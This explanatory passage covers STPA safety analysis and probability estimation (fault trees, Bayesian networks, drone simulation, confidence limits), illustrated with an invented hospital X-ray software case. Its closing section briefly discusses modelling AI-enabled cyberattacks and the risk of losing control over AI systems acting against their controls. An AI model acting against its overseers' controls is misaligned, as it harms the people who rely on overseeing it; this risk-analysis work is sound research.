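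Each entry gets one of four levels. "High" means a direct or credible path to harm, unsafe movement or unintended radiation. "Medium" covers conditions that are not immediately dangerous but could become so, and "Low" covers contained problems that mainly disrupt the work. "Annoyance" covers delays, frustration and mild anxiety.

Of the 35 UCAs tied to particular steps, 19 are rated High, 14 Medium, one Low and one Annoyance. Because more than half are at the top level, the rating gives the designers only limited help in deciding where to begin. The hospital's 16 catastrophic entries pose much the same difficulty, although the mammography team did not use a pure worst-case rating.

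Some boundaries are also debatable. Taking an X-ray before the patient is steady is rated High because of the unnecessary radiation, while involuntary movement that spoils the image during the X-ray is rated Medium. But a spoiled image often means another X-ray, so a second rater could put both at the same level. In the SHARD results, deciding too late that an image needs repeating is only an Annoyance, although the patient has to return another day. For someone who finds the journey and the procedure physically difficult, the result might be a missed diagnosis.

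Stefanakos and colleagues used most of their findings to refine the system's requirements, and did not use the ratings to choose which problems to remedy. For example, the X-ray must stay locked until the patient's posture is stable, the arms are still, the patient agrees and the radiographer confirms. Such a lock would be a fairly strong control in Leveson's ranking. The study gives each UCA a single rating, so readers can't see how much the team expects the lock to reduce the danger.

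### Checking ratings against outcomes

Leveson wrote in 2019 that she knew of no scientific evaluation of the risk matrix's accuracy, reliability or ability to predict. She presents her own four levels as one possible strategy and does not report testing them either. Gregorian and Yoo leave validation to future work, and they had no outside risk assessment to compare with their own because their helicopter is imaginary. Charnetzki and Pomales do not report checking their ratings against outcomes. The mammography team calls its severity ratings qualitative and says its results are inputs to further design and testing, not evidence of assured safety.

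Such a check would be difficult for a rare accident. An aircraft programme might wait decades for enough crashes to compare with its matrix, and by then the aircraft would have changed. A simple comparison would also make a correct rating look like a false alarm if the hospital rated a scenario as serious and fixed it so that it stopped occurring.

The X-ray software is easier to study because it marks 200 scans a day and a missed finding can come to light without serious harm to the patient. Before installation, two groups could rate the same scenarios separately to show whether ratings depend on who gives them. The hospital could then keep the ratings sealed and have radiologists record every urgent finding they discover on the routine list and its apparent cause. After a year, it could compare the order of the ratings with the number of cases from each cause, excluding causes it had fixed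 during the year. A cause that appeared in the records but on neither group's list would be an unmodelled hazard.

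## Estimating the probability of an STPA scenario

A rating such as "level 3" can put one scenario above another, but it can't tell the hospital how many patients a year will come to harm. To estimate that, analysts can break each scenario into a context, an unsafe control action (UCA) and a loss, and multiply the probabilities:

P(loss) = Σᵢ P(Cᵢ) × P(Uᵢ | Cᵢ) × P(L | Cᵢ and Uᵢ) + P(unmodelled)

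Cᵢ is a context, Uᵢ is the UCA in that context, L is the loss, and the vertical bar means "given". Σ sums over every scenario in the analysis. The last term covers all the routes to the loss that the analysis left out. The formula follows from the rules of probability, so only the numbers put into it are open to dispute.

| Factor | In the X-ray example | Possible source of the number |
|---|---|---|
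| P(context) | How often a scan with an urgent finding comes from a particular scanner | The hospital's records |
| P(UCA given context) | How often the software marks such a scan routine | Tests of the current version on scans whose findings radiologists have confirmed |
| P(loss given both) | How often the patient then waits too long and comes to harm | Recorded waiting times and doctors' reviews of past cases |
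| P(unmodelled) | Harm by any route missing from the analysis | No direct source |

The third factor is usually harder to measure than the first two. The hospital can't delay treatment on purpose to see what happens, so it has to learn from the few delays that occur anyway.

Suppose the hospital takes 1,000 scans with urgent findings a year (all the hospital's figures in this section are invented). The software marks 4% of them routine, which is 40 scans. For most of these, somebody notices the finding in time, but 25%, or 10 patients, wait too long. One in ten of those patients comes to harm:

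1,000 × 0.04 × 0.25 × 0.10 = 1 expected harm a year

This is an average. If the cases are independent, about 37% of years would pass with no harm at all.

The 25% accounts for the ward doctors and others who catch missed findings. Under STPA's worst-case rule, analysts ignore such safeguards, but an estimate of what will actually happen has to include them and be updated when they change. If the doctors stopped looking at routine images and the share rose to 75%, the expected harm would triple with no change in the software.

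The probabilities of several scenarios can be added only if no case belongs to more than one of them. This holds for the rows of a context table, because each scan fits exactly one row, but loss scenarios from STPA's fourth step often overlap. For example, a patient who lies down for an X-ray on the new scanner fits both the body-position scenario and the scanner scenario, so adding their probabilities would count that patient twice.

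### Leaving out the new scanner

Now suppose that 10% of the 1,000 scans come from a new scanner, and that the software misses 20% of the urgent findings on its images:

| Scanner | Scans | Miss rate | Missed | Wait too long | Expected harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 900 | 4% | 36 | 9 | 0.9 |
| New | 100 | 20% | 20 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1,000 | 5.6% | 56 | 14 | 1.4 |

A team that never thought of the scanner and used the old 4% for every scan would still estimate 1 expected harm a year. Leaving out that one context makes the estimate too low by 0.4 harms a year, and checking the arithmetic would not reveal the omission.

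The mistake depends on where the 4% came from. If the hospital had tested the software on a random sample of this year's scans, it would have measured about 5.6%, the right total, without considering which scanner took each image. But it would not have known that a tenth of the scans caused more than a third of the harm, so it would have had no reason to send the new scanner's images straight to a radiologist. Representative data can therefore correct the total when the analysis misses a context, but not when it misses a loss. These figures leave out the patient with an unnecessary chest drain because the hospital was counting only delays.

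Counting harms would take many years to reveal the error, since rates of 1 and 1.4 a year are hard to tell apart over a short period. Counting missed findings would reveal it sooner because there are more of them. If the hospital expected 40 missed findings in a year and radiologists recorded 56, chance alone would produce a count that high in only about 1% of years.

Even if the analysis includes every context, the inputs may be imprecise. If the 4% miss rate came from 8 misses in a test of 200 scans, its 95% confidence interval would be about 1.7% to 7.7%. The expected harm could then be anywhere from 0.4 to 1.9 a year, even if the hospital knew the other factors exactly.

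### Putting unsafe control actions into fault trees

Nuclear engineers have long used fault trees to combine probabilities. In a small tree for the hospital, a patient waits too long if the software withholds the urgent mark and nobody notices in time. These two events form a cut set, a combination that is enough to cause the unwanted event. Its probability is 0.04 × 0.25 = 1%. A network fault that loses an urgent mark, together with nobody noticing, is a second cut set. When the cut sets' probabilities are small, their sum is a good approximation of the total probability.

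EPRI, the power industry's research organisation, sponsored the development of a method that puts UCAs into such trees. Williams and Clark (2019), in *Using Systems Theoretic Perspectives for Risk-Informed Cyber Hazard Analysis*, describe this method, Hazard and Consequence Analysis for Digital Systems (HAZCADS), which they and others at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States built from STPA and fault tree analysis. It has six steps:

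1. Gather information on the plant, the system and known hazards.
2. Draw a control structure that shows the pipework and the digital network in one diagram.
3. Identify the UCAs.
4. Build an ordinary fault tree for the unwanted event.
5. Insert the UCAs into the tree as "undeveloped events", whose causes the analysts still have to work out.
6. Solve the tree and sort the cut sets by whether they contain hardware failures, UCAs or both.

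Williams and Clark tried the method on an imaginary feedwater system, which carries heat away from a reactor through two steam generators. The unwanted event was the loss of both generators. The ordinary fault tree had 36 cut sets. Adding the UCAs raised the number to 256: the original 36, 120 that combined UCAs with hardware failures, and 100 that consisted of UCAs alone. Eight of the system's 18 digital components appeared in no cut set, and Williams and Clark suggest concentrating limited security resources on the other ten. That is sensible if the control structure is complete and the eight play no part in other hazards.

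HAZCADS has no step for calculating probabilities, and Williams and Clark judge the cut sets qualitatively. Counting cut sets can't replace calculating probabilities, because those made only of UCAs are 39% of the total but could account for nearly all of the danger or hardly any of it.

### A probability for faulty reactor software

Researchers at Idaho National Laboratory and elsewhere went on to calculate probabilities. In *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) analysed a digital reactor shutdown system modelled on a real design. They combined STPA with a fault tree, then had to estimate the probability of each unsafe control action (UCA) with little test data.

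Their method assumes that software faults come from human mistakes during development. Analysts estimate the probability of those mistakes using techniques for studying human error, and from this they work out the probability that faults remain in the finished software. They then convert it to a failure probability by comparison with existing software:

P(failure) = φ × P(faults remain)

Here φ is the ratio of those two probabilities in comparable existing software. For a UCA by one of the processors that send the first shutdown signals, the result is 1.871 × 10⁻⁴, or about 1 in 5,300, though the evidence is much too imprecise to justify four digits. Bao and colleagues say that the method can give a rough estimate when data are very limited. It would suit the X-ray software badly, because it was built around coding mistakes rather than problems like a shortage of training images of patients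 lying down, and because nobody has a well-tested φ for such software.

The shutdown system has eight of these processors. If they failed independently, the probability of all eight failing together would be about 10⁻³⁰, which is zero for practical purposes. But they run the same software, so a fault in one is a fault in all. Bao and colleagues deal with this using a beta factor, the share of a component's failure probability that comes from a cause affecting a whole group. For software failures in all eight processors, they put it at 0.429:

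0.429 × 1.871 × 10⁻⁴ ≈ 8.0 × 10⁻⁵

Most of the remaining probability comes from failures shared by the two processors in one division of the system. A processor failing alone accounts for only 0.3%.

The beta factor depends on judgement too. Analysts grade eight defences against shared failures, such as redundancy, testing and safety culture, from A (worst) to E (best), and a table converts the grades into points. Redundancy got an A because all the processors run the same software. Changing that one grade to a B would cut the beta factor from 0.429 to 0.232 and nearly halve the estimated probability of losing all eight processors.

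The fault tree gives a failure probability of 1.27 × 10⁻⁶ for the whole shutdown system. More than 95% of this comes from control rods failing to drop because of a shared mechanical fault, and Bao and colleagues conclude that software has little effect on the system's reliability. However, the total is only about one-sixtieth of the probability that all eight processors fail together. Both figures can be right only if something else must go wrong along with the software, such as operators failing to shut down the reactor by hand. The low total therefore depends on the operators acting independently of the software, which they might not do if the same fault also affected their displays.

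### When two problems arise at the same time

The hospital could make a similar mistake with simple averages. Suppose it measures a miss rate of 4% over all its scans with urgent findings. Separately, it finds that nobody would notice an urgent finding in time on 25% of its routine scans. Multiplying these gives 10 patients who wait too long. But at night the images are worse and fewer people are around to notice a mistake:

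| | Scans with urgent findings | Miss rate | Nobody notices in time | Patients who wait too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 800 | 2% | 15% | 2.4 |
| Night | 200 | 12% | 65% | 15.6 |
| All | 1,000 | 4% | 25% | 18 |

Both averages are correct, yet 18 patients wait too long. The hospital should have measured how often nobody notices when the software misses a scan, which is 18 times out of 40, or 45%. This rate is the third factor in the formula at the start of the section, the probability of a loss given the UCA.

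### Assuming that the software always fails

The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Guidance for Addressing Common Cause Failure* (2021), a draft from the American nuclear industry, explains how to use STPA without estimating how often a UCA occurs. Analysts use the plant's existing risk model to calculate how much a complete failure of the digital system would raise the frequency of core damage and of a large early release of radioactive material. The system's risk reduction objective is the reduction needed to make this increase insignificant. If the increase is above a set threshold, the engineers have to change the design. Otherwise they carry out the STPA, score the controls for each loss scenario, and compare the scores with a benchmark based on the objective.

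If the X-ray software marked every scan routine and the other factors stayed the same, the expected harm would be 1,000 × 0.25 × 0.10 = 25 a year. A hospital willing to accept no more than 1 a year would need to reduce that harm 25-fold. It could calculate this reduction without knowing the software's miss rate.

Bao and colleagues object that such a cautious assumption can hide how much safety a plant gains from digital equipment. Another problem is that someone has to judge whether a given control score corresponds to a 25-fold reduction. Complete failure can also be a poor model of a learned component's mistakes. Staff would notice within hours if the software stopped marking anything urgent, but it could miss collapsed lungs on images from one scanner for months before anyone noticed.

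### Bayesian networks from STPA results

A full set of probabilities can be very large. *Safety Analysis of eVTOL Operations based on STPA* (Elizebeth, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found 317 UCAs in the operation of electric aircraft that take off vertically. With one context for each UCA, the decomposition would need 951 probabilities. The paper instead ranked the UCAs using scores, some of which came from experts.

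A Bayesian network can reduce the work of estimating probabilities when many scenarios share causes. It is a diagram of variables with arrows showing which depend on which. Each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables it depends on. Fatigue, for example, appears only once in the network even if it contributes to ten different UCAs, so the network also represents how those UCAs tend to occur together.

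In *Risk analysis methodology using STPA-based Bayesian network*, Basnet, BahooToroody and colleagues (2023) built such a network for remote ship pilotage in Finland. In this planned service, a pilot on shore guides a ship through a difficult channel using data and images sent from the ship. The STPA produced 23 UCAs and 279 scenarios, which the team grouped into 33 causal factors. The network has five layers, in which causal factors lead to UCAs, then hazards, then accidents and incidents, and then losses.

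The tables in such a network soon become unmanageable, because each extra yes/no cause doubles the number of combinations. Basnet and colleagues used a shortcut called a noisy-OR gate, which assumes that causes act independently. If pᵢ is the probability that cause i would produce the effect by itself, then for the causes that are present:

P(effect) = 1 − (1 − p₀) × (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × …

This cut the number of table entries from 4,197,444 to 354. Suppose a patient's lying position and the new scanner would each, on its own, make the X-ray software miss 20% of findings. For a patient who lies down on the new scanner, the formula without p₀ gives a miss rate of 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 36%. The true rate could be much higher if the two problems made each other worse.

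The term p₀, called the leak, is the probability of the effect when none of the listed causes is present. It corresponds to the unmodelled term in the decomposition. Basnet and colleagues set it to 0 for simplicity. In the hospital's version, a standing patient on an old scanner would then have no chance of a missed finding. Setting the leak to 0 assumes that the list of causes is complete, which an STPA can't establish. A hospital could instead try several values and see how much the result changes, but it would have no data for choosing among them.

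No remote pilotage service existed to supply data, so the probabilities came from several other places:

- A year of incident reports from conventional pilotage in Finland gave the rates of equipment failure and of hazards leading to accidents.
- Thirteen years of Finnish accident investigations gave the probability of each loss after an accident.
- Experts estimated the causes that are new to remote pilotage.

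The first two sources are reasonable if a collision does the same damage whether the pilot is aboard or remote. The expert estimates are weaker. The experts worked on a project developing remote pilotage, and they had to choose from four categories, which corresponded to probabilities of 0.002, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.1 per ship. An expert who thought a failure would happen on one ship in 10,000 still had to choose the lowest category, one in 500. If ten independent causes got this rating and any of them was enough to produce a UCA, the network would put the probability of the UCA at about 2% per ship.

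The team also assumed that a causal factor always produces the UCAs linked to it, because STPA's entries describe causes that way. This is plausible for a single entry, such as "the pilot doesn't send the plan because of fatigue", but less so once the team has grouped many entries under one factor. The assumption then implies that a tired pilot makes every mistake listed under fatigue.

Later work has used these networks to choose between safety measures. *Selecting cost-effective risk control option for advanced maritime operations* compares all 524,288 combinations of 19 measures for remote pilotage. Such comparisons are often easier to defend than the totals. If the hospital has overestimated the share of delayed patients who come to harm, sending the new scanner's images straight to a radiologist will prevent fewer harms than the hospital expects, but so will every other measure that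 prevents delays, so their ranking stays the same. The ranking can be wrong if a measure affects something outside the network, for instance by giving ward doctors a reason to stop looking at images.

### Testing a drone in simulation

For a learned component, developers can measure P(UCA given context) directly by creating the context and watching what the component does. *RL-STPA* does this for control programs trained by reinforcement learning. Analysts divide a mission into stages, list UCAs for each stage, and then run the trained program in simulation while varying the conditions:

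| What varies | Range |
|---|---|
| Random noise in the sensors | Standard deviation from 0 to 0.5 |
| Blocked part of the sensors' view | 0 to 50% |
| Sensor delay | 0 to 5 frames |
| Delay in carrying out commands | 0 to 5 time steps |
| Random noise in carrying out commands | Standard deviation from 0 to 0.5 |
| Wind | 0 to 40 mph (18 m/s) |
| Fog density | 0 to 1 |

The ranges also include moving obstacles. With five values for each row of the table, there would be 78,125 combinations, and testing each one with 20 flights would take more than 1.5 million flights.

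The demonstration concerns a small drone that delivers packages in a forest, and it varies only the wind and the arrangement of trees. The drone had to get past a tree and reach a target on the other side:

| Wind speed | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 100% |
| 2.25 m/s | 100% |
| 4.5 m/s | 95% |
| 9 m/s | 55% |
| 18 m/s | 40% |

With a cluster of three trees and no wind, the rate was 90%. The paper traces the failures mainly to a UCA in which the drone steers too weakly to keep a safe distance, though in medium wind it sometimes steered too hard.

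These are conditional probabilities, so an operator would also need to know how often each wind speed occurs. In an invented example, the wind at a sheltered site is 2.25 m/s or less on 70% of flights, 4.5 m/s on 20%, 9 m/s on 8% and 18 m/s on 2%. The drone would fail on about 5.8% of flights past a single tree. At an exposed site where those shares are 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, it would fail on 16.5%. The unweighted average of the five rows, 22%, applies to neither site because it depends on which wind speeds the testers chose.

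The success rate also doesn't measure one of the hazards in the paper's STPA, which is that the drone comes within 0.25 metres of an obstacle. In the flights with one tree and no wind, the drone reached the target every time but sometimes came closer than that. The 100% success rate in the first row therefore understates how often this hazard occurred.

The paper concludes that the drone is safe to deploy in conditions close to those of its original training, with obstacles of the same size and wind up to 4.5 m/s. The results don't support a conclusion this strong. The tests without wind used 20 flights, and the tests at each wind speed may also have used 20, since all the percentages are multiples of five. One failure in 20 flights is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate as high as 22%.

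*RL-STPA* acknowledges that its tests may miss rare cases, that they show correlations but don't explain why the network acts as it does, and that a real forest may contain dangers the simulator can't reproduce. People also have to decide how to divide up the mission. In response to the results, the team trained the drone further in wind and penalised it for flying too close to obstacles, but the paper doesn't report how the retrained drone performed.

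### What 300 tests without a failure show

Developers often have no failures to count. A clean record still limits how high the failure rate can plausibly be. With a true failure rate of p, the chance of no failure in n independent trials is again (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives a 95% upper limit on p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Suppose the X-ray software marks all 300 test scans that have urgent findings. The 95% upper confidence limit on its miss rate is then 0.99%, or about 1%. If the software missed 1% or more of such scans, it would have less than a 5% chance of marking all 300. With a miss rate of 1% and the earlier figures for waiting and harm, the hospital would expect at most 0.25 harms a year from this UCA.

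All 300 scans must show an urgent finding, so the hospital would learn much less from 300 ordinary scans. The scans must also be independent. If they came from 60 patients with five scans each, they could provide little more information than 60 independent scans, for which the limit is about 5%.

The limit applies only to the mix of conditions in the test. If 30 of the 300 scans came from the new scanner, the limit for that scanner alone is 9.5%, although the limit for the whole test is 1%. Supporting a limit of one in a million would take about 3 million trials without a failure.

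Retraining starts the count again, because a new version may do worse on some patients. The hospital sees about 250 urgent findings in three months. If the supplier released a new version every quarter, no version would stay in use long enough to reach 300.

The hospital could test a new version of the software overnight on a library of old scans with confirmed findings, but the supplier must not train on those scans. If the software missed five of them and the supplier retrained it until it caught all five, a perfect score on the same scans would no longer support the 1% limit. The library would also need new scans whenever the hospital's patients or equipment changed.

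### Cyberattacks and loss of control

When tests and records are lacking, analysts have to rely more on experts. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, did this for nine kinds of cyberattack in which criminals or governments might use AI. Their models don't come from STPA, but they break the risk down in a similar way:

expected damage per year = attackers × attacks per attacker × P(success) × damage per success

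The team first estimated the risk with little or no use of AI, from threat intelligence, past cases and expert review. It then estimated how each factor would change with an AI model that reached a given score on two tests of hacking skill. For one of the nine attacks, nine security experts made estimates, discussed their differences and estimated again. Language models simulating experts supplied estimates on a larger scale. A program combined the answers by repeatedly drawing random values from each expert's range.

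An attack succeeds only if each of its steps does, so modest disagreements about the steps compound. If one expert gives each of five steps an 80% chance and another gives each 60%, their estimates for the whole attack are 33% and 8%. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) estimated the probability of success for only one step of an attack on a large company.

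Murray and colleagues found that the experts disagreed more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and more about harder test tasks than easier ones. The language models tended to predict less risk than the human experts and gave narrower ranges. Narrower ranges are better only if they usually contain the true value, which nobody can check yet for future attacks. Murray and colleagues recommend against basing decisions on their exact numbers at this stage. They argue that the numbers are still worth publishing because they let other experts see exactly where they disagree, which is harder when everyone writes only "high".

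In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci and colleagues considered this kind of modelling for the loss of control over AI and decided against it. Jakub Kryś worked on both papers, so the decision doesn't reflect a general objection to quantifying risk. Cyberattacks have a standard catalogue of steps, MITRE ATT&CK, and decades of records. Carlucci and colleagues argue that loss of control, by contrast, has no accepted way to divide a scenario into steps, no past catastrophe from which to estimate a rate, and no reliable tests of an AI model's propensity to act against its controls.

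The cyber models also rely on opinion for their most important input, the effect of future AI, but their starting point comes partly from real attacks and can be checked against next year's attacks. For loss of control, even the failure-free formula gives little help. Ten years without a catastrophe would put the 95% upper limit on the annual probability at 26%, and only if the AI systems and the ways people used them had stayed the same throughout.

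Experts could still put a probability on each step of a loss-of-control scenario, and doing so might show which step they disagreed about most. But they would have no past rate to compare with the product of those probabilities, and it would not account for scenarios they had left out. The hospital is in a better position because it can defend a miss rate for one software version on the kinds of scan it has tested, and can check that rate against the findings radiologists record. Its estimate of 1.4 harms a year is harder to defend, because few patients come to harm and the figure covers only delays on the two types of scanner in the hospital's model.
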